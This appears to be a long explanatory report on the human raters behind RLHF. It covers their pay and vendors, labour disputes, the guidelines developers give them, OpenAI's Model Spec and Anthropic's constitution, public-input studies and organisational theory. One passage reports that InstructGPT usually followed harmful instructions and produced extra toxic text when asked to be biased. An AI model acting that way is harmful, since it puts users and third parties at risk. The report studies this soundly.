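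Raters in richer countries can also be poorly paid. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that raters for Bard, Google's early chatbot, earned as little as $14 an hour through the vendors Appen and Accenture. GlobalLogic's raters, all in the United States, started at $16 an hour. Those hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their share.

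Workers in the union survey reported median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity convert this to $22,620 a year, which assumes 52 weeks of work and leaves out unpaid waiting. A worker who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.75 for each hour at the computer.

### The move to specialists

General raters now work alongside professionals who earn far more. According to 凤凰网's feature, general ratings had made earlier chatbots good at sounding clever, but the chatbots remained unreliable except in programming, where work can be checked automatically. In other fields, so the feature explains, developers began to pay professionals to define good work, partly by writing rubrics.

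PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise the highest rate in the table below to attorneys. The news agency AFP found Outlier, another Scale AI subsidiary, seeking experts in biology, Malay and Spanish-language computer coding.

| Vendor or recruiter | Work | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, Kenya | Safety labels for OpenAI | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax; Sama says $1.46 to $3.74 | Perrigo |
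| Appen and Accenture | Reviewing Bard's answers | As little as $14 an hour | Popular Science |
| GlobalLogic, United States | Rating for Google | From $16 an hour; $20 or more for super raters | Fraizer |
| Outlier | Expert work | $30 to $50 an hour, advertised | AFP |
| Mercor | Copywriting | From $45 an hour, advertised | 凤凰网 |
| Recruiters for AI training work | Legal work | $400 an hour, advertised | PYMNTS |

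An advertised rate is a poor guide to income because the work can pause. Katya had planned to save for a flat with the pay from her first Mercor job, but the job paused after two days.

According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who do this better-paid work include professionals who have lost their jobs or fear losing them, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Futurism, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names two of these workers: Katie Williams, a 30-year-old video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, and Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024.

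A lawyer is more likely than a general rater to notice a false statement about the law, but has no special authority on whether an answer to someone who is panicking should be warm or blunt. If developers also send questions of tone to specialists, they replace one group's tastes with those of a more educated group. GlobalLogic already had something like this arrangement. Its super raters usually held master's degrees or doctorates and earned more than generalists, but Fraizer reports that they did the same kind of work.

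### The market in 2026

Mercor shows how quickly the business has grown. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad, then switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data because developers kept asking for them. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) cites a financial document, obtained by The Information, which says that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its main customers.

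About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, a much larger share than Sama's workers took home from the OpenAI project. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because Sama's is net of tax and leaves out benefits and supervisors' wages, while contractors normally pay tax and insurance out of what they receive.

Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or about $2.3 million a day. That fits Bloomberg's figure of more than $2 million a day, which Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* repeats. Mercor told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that number held throughout the half-year, they each earned about $520 a week on average, or less than 12 hours' pay at $45 an hour. Most of them must therefore work part-time, earn less than the advertised rates, or both.

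The other large vendors compete for the same customers. Scale AI has long served OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Surge AI concentrates on preference data for RLHF, and Handshake AI recruits through its links with universities. Because several developers buy from the same vendors, rival models may be trained on feedback from some of the same people. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this overlap is, but it could make the models' answers more alike even if each developer wrote its own guidelines.

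Relying on a few customers also leaves vendors exposed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to banks and other large companies. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software environments where models can practise tasks with less need for human ratings.

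Sama dropped OpenAI as a client in February 2022, saying OpenAI had asked it to collect images that turned out to include illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted illegal images. Sama employees said managers gave them a different reason, which was TIME's reporting on the company's work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to lower-paid projects, and the others lost their jobs.

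In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November it was closing down, according to a letter to its creditors quoted in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

### How many raters there are, and which ones talk

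No one outside the industry can say how many raters there are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest tens of thousands but add that public data is not enough to determine the number. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated in 2025 that Google alone might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reports that Outlier has 900,000 workers. A platform's total can include people who signed up but did little paid work, so it may not be comparable with Mercor's weekly figure. The number of raters can also change quickly. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters working on Google's products in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May.

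Accounts of who the raters are depend on where researchers looked. AFP reports that the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers are mostly between 18 and 30, live in low-wage countries and are poorly paid for their level of education. In the American union survey, 52% of those who gave their gender were women, and 80% of those who gave their race or ethnicity were white. The share who were white is close to the 82% among Anthropic's general crowdworkers in 2022, although neither survey drew a random sample.

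The union survey's 160 respondents worked for 28 vendors. Even if all of them had worked on Google's products, they would be just over 1% of Wait's estimate for that company. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints had more reason to reply. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT raters, in which nobody called the pay unfair, may have understated discontent, because the company was asking people it paid. The true level of discontent could lie anywhere between the two results.

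These gaps are harder to close because raters often sign non-disclosure agreements. Most of those in 凤凰网's feature asked for pseudonyms for fear of retaliation. The vendors have much better information. Mercor, for example, holds CVs, interviews and work records, so it could in principle calculate what share of its ratings came from each profession or age group.

Noyb, a European digital rights organisation, announced complaints against Scale AI in October 2026 over how Outlier tracks its workers.

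### Disputes over who is in charge

American law gives employees rights that independent contractors lack, including a minimum wage and overtime pay. Many raters are contractors, though AWU-CWA and TechEquity give two different figures for their share of survey respondents, 19% and 23%. Raters who are employees may still disagree with a developer about who employs them.

In early 2025, Levario and other union members at GlobalLogic sent their fellow raters a survey about pay and conditions. The company soon restricted discussion of these topics on its internal channels, and then fired Levario. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects collective action at work, as Eidelson reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (2025). In a recording, a manager told raters that money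 and days off were not "work-appropriate to share with everyone". GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

Google replied that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet". It said it chose suppliers carefully, expected them to treat workers fairly and audited their compliance with its code of conduct. The board had earlier ruled that Alphabet had enough control over other contract staff to count as their employer. In April 2025 a court nullified one such ruling. These cases concerned control over working conditions. They don't establish who controls a rater's judgements, because a company can leave pay to a vendor and still write the guidelines itself.

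Workers have also organised in Kenya, where moderators who had worked on Facebook's content sued the company and voted to form a union, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. Facebook said it required its outsourcing partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". In April 2025, content moderators from nine countries formed a trade union alliance.

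Such disputes could affect the data as well as the raters' lives. Raters who discuss their work can compare how they read an unclear guideline and may object to it together. If a vendor discourages discussion, or raters see colleagues dismissed for speaking up, objections are less likely to reach whoever wrote the guideline.

### Who settles what a label means

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for computer vision. They used constructivist grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what they observe instead of testing a hypothesis, and treat their own interpretation as part of the result. Earlier studies had mostly traced biased labels to annotators' personal views, but Miceli and colleagues examined the hierarchy around the annotators and the rules that people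 in it had come to take for granted.

In later work, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe how this hierarchy works. The client supplies the categories, and the company generally interprets the images according to them. Workers who are in doubt or disagree often trust their managers' judgement. If raters of chatbot answers behave the same way, a dataset from hundreds of people could largely reflect the views of a client and a few managers.

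The Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, a summary of this research, argues against blaming annotators alone for faulty data. It calls for records of the people, hierarchies and reasons behind each set of labels. That goes further than the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose indicators on human data cover instructions and labour conditions but not who settled disagreements.

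*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* gives more weight to the workers. The researchers interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies, again in computer vision. They found that workers' social positions influenced how they collected and labelled images involving identity. Social biases could enter the data when the client's instructions did not address these differences in perspective.

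The two lines of research are compatible. A client can impose its categories through the vendor if it defines them closely, but workers end up deciding the sensitive matters it leaves open. Neither finding necessarily applies to chatbots, and two companies can't represent a whole industry. Comparing answers also differs from labeling images, because the rater has to judge which answer is better overall. A rater who is unsure how to weigh warmth against brevity may ask a manager, but the manager may know no more than the rater about what the developer wants.

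## What the guidelines tell raters to do

Rater guidelines should settle which answer a developer would prefer when neither the rater nor a manager knows. Developers have published few of these guidelines, and the fullest date from 2022 and 2023. Journalists have described a few others. The guidelines use six main methods to steer raters, and each leaves something for the rater to decide.

| Device | What it does | What the rater still decides |
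|---|---|---|
| Definition | Fixes what a word such as "harmful" covers | Whether an answer fits the definition |
| Priority order | Ranks criteria that conflict | How badly an answer fails on each criterion |
| Worked example | Gives the correct judgement on one case | Which new cases resemble it |
| Forbidden ground | Rules out a reason for preferring an answer | Which of the remaining reasons matters most |
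| Tie-breaking rule | Settles pairs that the other criteria leave level | Whether a pair is level |
| Permission to skip | Lets a rater pass on some prompts | Whether to use the permission |

### Definitions, priorities and ties

OpenAI published unusually detailed instructions for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer addressed the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. Raters had to remember that "football" might not mean American football and "the president" might not mean the American president. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer said that she hadn't, while one that called the reasons unclear was misleading. Harm included damage to property, the environment and institutions, and a harmless answer treated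 people kindly.

For most tasks, OpenAI told raters to rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. It made an exception if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside "high stakes" fields such as loans, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

OpenAI left raters to decide what counts as close to therapy, so two raters can follow the rule and still disagree about the warm and blunt answers to the user panicking about a presentation. Both may find the blunt answer much more useful and only slightly unkind. If one sees the request as ordinary advice, all three conditions hold and that rater chooses the blunt answer. If the other thinks that calming a panicking person is close to therapy, the exception doesn't apply and that rater chooses the warm answer.

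When two answers were about equally helpful but faulty in different ways, OpenAI told raters to ask which fault was more likely to harm the user, and to record a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, raters had to imagine which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This let them apply their own taste, within the limits of what people expect from customer service.

The design of the rating screen also mattered. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, whereas NVIDIA's later project did not allow them. OpenAI's raters also had to mark whether each answer expressed a moral judgement, on the same screen where they flagged violent content and harmful advice. A rater who might have welcomed moral guidance could have taken this as a hint that OpenAI did not want it.

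A separate test measured how well models continued rude or violent text without becoming toxic. Raters scored each continuation for toxicity and for continuity, meaning how naturally it followed from the preceding text. If two continuations were both plausible, OpenAI told raters to rank the less toxic one higher, even if it was slightly less plausible.

The printed instructions for this test contradict themselves, however. They introduce a scale from 0 to 2, then explain continuity with scores of 1, 4 and 7, and later give a plausible continuation a 2, which would be close to the worst score on a seven-point scale. Ouyang and colleagues say they amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent, but this inconsistency remained in the published version. Raters had to work out the intended scale themselves or ask.

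### A different order for training

These excerpts all come from OpenAI's final evaluations. When raters labelled InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues had them prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. The published priority order is therefore the opposite of the one raters followed when labelling data for the reward model.

Suppose a user asks for a persuasive article claiming that a safe vaccine is dangerous. One answer provides the article, and the other declines and corrects the claim. A rater following the training order would generally favour the article, but under the evaluation order the same rater would favour the correction, because the article is false and could lead people to refuse the vaccine.

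Ouyang and colleagues worried that a model trained to refuse some requests might also refuse innocent ones. They also thought the right amount of caution depended on the application, so developers should be able to adjust it later.

The finished model's behaviour is consistent with the order of priorities used in training. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even if the result could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. But the researchers did not train a second model with the order reversed, so they could not measure how much of this behaviour came from the guidelines. A model trained on demonstrations of following instructions might have behaved similarly under either order.

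### Rules on political topics

OpenAI published part of its guidelines for training ChatGPT in February 2023, after users complained that the chatbot was politically biased. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives examples of the rules for the company's raters, whom it calls reviewers. The rules range from specific ones, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics.

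According to Fortune (2023), the extract is dated July 2022 and has a section on "culture war" topics. The section covers abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights, and cultural conflicts over values, morality and lifestyle. The extract allowed ChatGPT to give a user an argument for burning more fossil fuels. ChatGPT was not allowed to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

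These two examples cover only the extremes, so raters have to use their own judgment for the cases in between. If a user asks for the strongest argument for a nineteenth-century war of conquest, one rater may see an ordinary historical debate and accept an argument in the chatbot's own voice. Another may think the war was close to genocide and insist that the chatbot attribute the argument to people of the time.

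OpenAI also forbade reviewers to favour any political group and said that any political bias that still emerged was a bug. But reviewers can break this rule without noticing. If most of them share an opinion, an answer that assumes it may look neutral to them. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem by promising clearer instructions on bias and controversial figures. It also said it was working on a way to publish summary demographics of its reviewers, since their backgrounds could be another source of bias.

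OpenAI supplemented its written rules with weekly meetings, where it answered reviewers' questions and clarified the rules. It said it learned a lot from the reviewers' expertise. Outsiders who read only the extract miss whatever guidance the company gave in those meetings.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, reportedly gives reviewers a politically one-sided instruction. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, citing Business Insider, reports that xAI tells internal reviewers to challenge its chatbot's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Musk has accused rival companies of political correctness and said xAI focuses on truth. The evidence for the instruction is a press report rather than a text xAI published, and it is unclear whether the reviewers' work was used for training, evaluation or both.

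An instruction about which answers to check can skew the results even if reviewers judge every answer honestly. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers that unfairly favour progressive positions and 100 that unfairly favour conservative ones. Reviewers told to concentrate on the progressive answers might catch 60 of those and only 20 of the others, even if they recognise every unfair answer they examine closely. That would leave 40 answers that unfairly favour progressive positions and 80 that unfairly favour conservative ones.

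### One rule at a time

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked raters narrower questions about a dialogue model called Sparrow. It divided good behaviour into separate rules and asked raters about one rule at a time (Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). A rater judging Sparrow against a rule on insults did not have to weigh an insult against a factual mistake.

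In the panicking speaker's case, such a rater might decide only whether the blunt answer is insulting. Someone else, usually the engineer who combines the scores into a reward, then decides how much an insult should count against a useful plan. Guidelines like InstructGPT's leave part of that decision to raters. Raters who answer narrow questions still have some discretion, because people can disagree about whether "stop overthinking" is an insult.

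Rubrics can restrict raters in a similar way. A rater who thinks a criterion carries too many points can't record that view on a form where raters can only mark whether an answer meets the criterion.

### Permission to skip

Guideline authors can also influence the data by deciding who may decline a prompt. Until late 2024, GlobalLogic's raters working on Google's Gemini chatbot could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Android Authority quotes the old rule, which named coding and mathematics as examples. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that GlobalLogic then announced a change from Google that ended this permission. For example, a rater with no scientific background could no longer skip a specialised question about cardiology.

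Under the new rule, raters had to judge the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that raters could then skip a prompt only if it or the answer lacked a large amount of information or contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the old rule had improved accuracy by passing prompts to people who knew more.

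Suppose 2 raters in a pool of 100 know cardiology, and the vendor assigns prompts at random. If the other 98 skip every cardiology prompt, only the two specialists judge those answers. If nobody may skip, 98% of the judgements on those prompts come from people who can't check the medicine. They can still judge clarity, length and tone, so a fluent answer with the wrong dose may beat an awkward one with the right dose. The notes help only if an engineer uses them to remove these judgements or give them less weight.

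The reports are based on internal guidance that TechCrunch saw. Google told Engadget that contractors' ratings do not directly affect its systems. If so, the rule affected evaluation more than training, and its main risk was that Google would overestimate how good Gemini was at specialised subjects. That error could still affect the model indirectly, for example if Google used the ratings to choose between two versions.

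### The same answers under two guidelines

In later research, OpenAI used one prompt about whether a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, would help the US economy. Two answers could both be accurate but differ in directness. The balanced answer would include evidence from trials, arguments for and against, and an explanation that the effect would depend on the size of the payment and how the government funded it. The direct answer would include the same evidence, then the conclusion that a modest payment would probably help, with reduced work as the main risk.

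The first of two hypothetical sets of guidelines builds on InstructGPT's definition of helpfulness: "Prefer the answer that best resolves the question the user asked, as long as it presents the evidence fairly." A rater starts with the user's question, which is whether the policy would help. Both answers present the evidence fairly, but only the direct one reaches a conclusion, so the rater labels it better.

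Under the second set, answers should avoid taking a position on controversial topics, a broad rule that OpenAI gave as an example in 2023. The rater decides that basic income is controversial because people disagree about it along political lines. Only the direct answer takes a position, so this time the rater labels the balanced answer as better.

The rater's opinion of basic income did not matter in either case, and neither did the rater's own taste for direct or balanced answers.

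Guidelines have a large effect on the model even when raters follow them only moderately often. If three quarters of the comparisons follow the guidelines, the direct answer's reward is about 1.1 higher than the alternative's under the first set and 1.1 lower under the second. With the penalty β at 0.5, training would multiply the odds of the direct answer by 9 under the first set and divide them by 9 under the second, so two models that started out identical would differ in those odds by a factor of 81.

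Raters could still regain some influence by deciding what counts as "controversial". OpenAI's published list of culture-war topics did not name basic income, so a rater who considers it a technical question for economists might decide that the rule doesn't apply and choose whichever answer seems better. If many raters think this way, the label depends on what they regard as political.

In other cases, raters already prefer what the guidelines require. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public what they wanted from an answer to this prompt, without giving them rules on neutrality. On average, participants favoured arguments on both sides and disliked a one-sided stance. Raters like these would probably favour the balanced answer with or without the second set of guidelines, so their labels would not show whether those guidelines had any effect.

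### Who writes and approves the rules

In the cases with clear evidence, developers wrote the rules or ordered the changes. OpenAI's researchers wrote the InstructGPT instructions, and OpenAI wrote the 2023 rules on political topics. Google ordered the change to the skipping rule, and GlobalLogic relayed it. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues thanked one person for help with Sparrow's legal rules and others for advice on toxicity, fairness and bias. Raters could ask questions and sometimes prompt a revision, but there is no sign that any of these companies gave them a vote on the final text.

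OpenAI has given more detail about who writes its Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024 and publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final updates. Researchers, lawyers, product managers, and policy and communications staff all take part.

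Some of the people who influence rater guidelines have concerns that a rater would not share. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its aims. Suppose a lawyer asks for more caution in answers about living people because a defamation suit would be expensive. If the rater guidelines include that request, raters will choose cautious answers, and the data will look as if the raters themselves were worried about defamation.

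Involving many departments makes it less likely that one researcher's taste will decide a rule, but it does not make the group representative of users. Everyone with a formal say works for OpenAI, and the company decides which outside comments to accept.

### The Model Spec and the raters

The Model Spec resolves conflicts through levels of authority. Users and developers can't override its hard rules, such as the one against helping someone build a bomb. Defaults apply until somebody asks for something else. For example, a user's request to be insulted in a comic "roast" normally overrides a default against abuse. Only an explicit instruction can change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, whereas context alone can change the defaults on tone and style.

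OpenAI also uses worked examples, usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to a difficult prompt. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, while the unacceptable one first asks the user to consider the ethics of the business. For grey areas, OpenAI lists considerations to weigh. For example, a model acting on a user's behalf should prefer reversible steps, but must balance this against finishing the task efficiently.

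Under the Spec, OpenAI's models should also be warm without telling white lies that flatter users against their interests. In the presentation example, a warm answer can tell the user that panic is normal, but it should not promise a brilliant presentation with no reason to expect one.

OpenAI says it uses the Spec for training and evaluation, but its 2026 account of how it writes and applies the document doesn't mention paid raters. The company wrote the Spec mainly for people, including its own employees, users and policymakers, and says the Spec omits some internal policy distinctions. Raters may work from the Spec itself, from longer internal guidelines, or from short rubrics that cover only a few of its rules, and each would give them a different amount of discretion.

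The Spec is also an unreliable guide to what raters have taught any particular model. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind. Training can also accidentally teach something that conflicts with the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly in a new setting. A model may therefore depart from the Spec even if raters followed their instructions.

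### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

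Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision removed much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. The revision also added guidance on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person wants. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

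If raters now work from this text, they have more discretion over tone than before. "Care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, so one rater may prefer an answer that reassures the panicking speaker, while another may prefer one that gives a quick, usable plan.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI treated some values as style. The revision dropped or reduced passages about kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which Mowshowitz would have given more authority. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples as too easy, because several principles support the same answer in each and readers don't learn which principle should take priority when they conflict. Rater guidelines can have the same problem, since an example that every rater would have judged correctly without it doesn't change any labels.

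OpenAI does not claim that its models already meet the new standard. According to the 凤凰网 news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* ("OpenAI restructures its AI model guidelines", 2026), the company is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles. The behaviour of models from 2026 or earlier may therefore not reflect this version of the guidelines.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a 2024 newsletter article, explains that in the company's original method, its engineers wrote the principles that guided AI feedback. One principle called for the most helpful, honest and harmless response, and another ruled out toxic, racist or sexist responses.

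Anthropic's principles were short compared with OpenAI's Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, describes the Model Spec as a comprehensive set of detailed guidelines, and associates Anthropic's approach with broad principles and with traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

Mowshowitz finds that Claude's current constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec remains a set of rules for action, and thinks the October revision may have widened this difference. A rater applying a rule would check whether an answer breaks it, while a rater applying an ideal of character would have to imagine what a good and wise assistant would write. Raters with different ideas of goodness would imagine different answers.

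It is unclear whether the people on Anthropic's feedback platforms see the constitution, use separate guidelines based on it, or do work for which neither matters much. If they receive the same light instructions as raters did in 2022, they would do much of the interpretation themselves, whereas detailed rubrics would leave most of it to the people who wrote the rubrics.

### What happened when OpenAI asked the public

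For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tested how far people outside the company agree with its rules. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each prompt by personal preference, without reading or applying the Spec.

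OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and rank the same answers by how well they followed it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably overstates how much the public agrees with the text itself. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, and the company thinks this training influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Where the text was vague, the model may have interpreted it in a way most people like. A different model could have produced a different figure. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and the participants were few and not representative of the world's population.

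Researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether that wording matched participants' rankings better. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed that participants would probably want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automatic method missed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

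Employees then decided what to accept based on company policy, practical limits, and risks that participants did not have to consider, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main outcomes.

| Proposal | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content written for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted | It clarified an ambiguous rule |
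| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and product work needed |

The adopted change mostly clarified what OpenAI already intended. On the other two, many participants wanted something OpenAI was unwilling to allow, at least for now. Refusing can be sensible, because someone ranking four answers to one political prompt has no reason to consider what happens if campaigns generate millions of them. But the refusals left OpenAI's employees with the final decision on the questions where the public disagreed with them.

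Hitzig and colleagues also collected criteria for judging answers from the same participants. Each person rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

Some criteria contradicted each other. In one prompt, a manager calls women too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the answer both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone. Hitzig and colleagues then used a language model and human review to produce a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. The list for the hiring prompt left out both the moral objection and the neutral tone. Its criteria were that the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype,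 mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage advertising jobs to men only.

A short list is easier to apply, but a rater who received it would not know that participants were divided on tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

The researchers' formula for the full lists also affects whose criteria count. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Criteria written by participants were rated only by their authors, so a ready-made criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as a participant's criterion with the same average. This is a reasonable precaution against one person's odd idea, but it also means the researchers influenced the result when they chose which criteria everyone would see.

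Hitzig and colleagues tested the lists on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, about 30% of whom had not taken part before. When comparing two answers, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about three quarters of pairs. Even criteria that came from the public and applied to a single prompt predicted the group's preferences much better than an individual's choices.

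## What theory predicts about guideline authors and raters

Guideline authors write rules for judging answers they will never see, and raters apply those rules. Legislatures and government agencies divide work in a similar way, as do company owners and managers, and social scientists have long argued over which side has control. Some of their theories imply that guideline authors decide nearly everything important in a preference dataset, while others imply that raters decide a great deal because no set of rules covers every case.

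### The case for the authors

A company's owners may have the right to make a decision but leave it to a manager who knows more. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a superior has probability E of learning enough to judge the options, and a subordinate has probability e. An informed superior chooses the option they like best, while an uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing without information risks a worse result. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

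A developer has formal authority over every label, since it can discard any of them. But if its reviewers examine one comparison in ten and raters always form a view, the raters have real authority over the other 90%. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors check less when they have too many subordinates or too little time. Few developers could review 160,000 comparisons, the number Anthropic used in 2022.

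So far the theory favours the raters. But superiors don't need to check as much if their subordinates want the same things, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. Superiors can increase congruence through recruitment, training, and rules that limit what subordinates may do.

Screening raters for agreement with a developer's researchers can favor people who share the researchers' tastes. Suppose a developer gives candidates 20 comparisons and hires anyone who matches its researchers on at least 15, the same 75% cut-off that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Half the candidates share the researchers' tastes and agree with them 80% of the time, while the rest agree 65% of the time. About 80% of the like-minded candidates pass, compared with 25% of the others, so like-minded raters make up about 77% of those hired.

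A real screening test may have less effect. OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with one another slightly more often than its screened raters did. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build values into their models, found no information on rater hiring for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work, so it is unclear whether the company still screens raters in this way.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that screening raters for agreement makes sense if their job is to extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Designers can then overrule any label they think is wrong, test raters against answers fixed in advance, and remove those who differ too often. The same methods would be self-defeating if the raters were supposed to represent the public, because they would remove people for holding different views.

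Developers can also control labels that nobody checks. In 1987 the political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that politicians with little time to oversee an agency can steer it through the procedures it must follow, a theory outlined in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. Developers set many such procedures for rating, including which pairs raters see, whether they may record a tie or skip a prompt, and how many people judge each pair.

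It also decides which labels to keep. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtered out the raters who gave the most inconsistent judgements. This reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so removing them, which an engineer may think of as cleaning the data, also changed the preferences recorded in the data.

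The analogies with companies and agencies are imperfect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates look for projects that their superiors haven't thought of, and close supervision discourages them from looking. Raters choose between answers that a language model has already written, so checking more of their work discourages little initiative. Checking works best where the guidelines are clear, because raters and reviewers both know in advance which choice is wrong. Where the guidelines don't cover a case, reviewers can only judge the rater's choice by their own taste.

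Vendors fit the theory poorly too. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who delegate to a middleman whose aims lie between theirs and their subordinates', which gives the subordinates some protection. A vendor mainly wants low costs and another contract, so its aims don't lie between the developer's taste and the raters'. The comparison with government may understate developers' power, because agencies have legal powers of their own and raters don't.

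### The case for the raters

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare staff and other public employees who deal with people directly. These employees have to make so many judgements of their own that, in Lipsky's view, their decisions add up to the policy citizens experience. For example, prison guards reported inmates for "silent insolence", and each guard had to decide what counted as a dirty look.

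Adding rules doesn't always reduce this discretion. Welfare departments' regulations were so long, contradictory and changeable that staff could apply them only selectively. InstructGPT's raters had a small version of this problem when one set of instructions contained two different scales for the same score.

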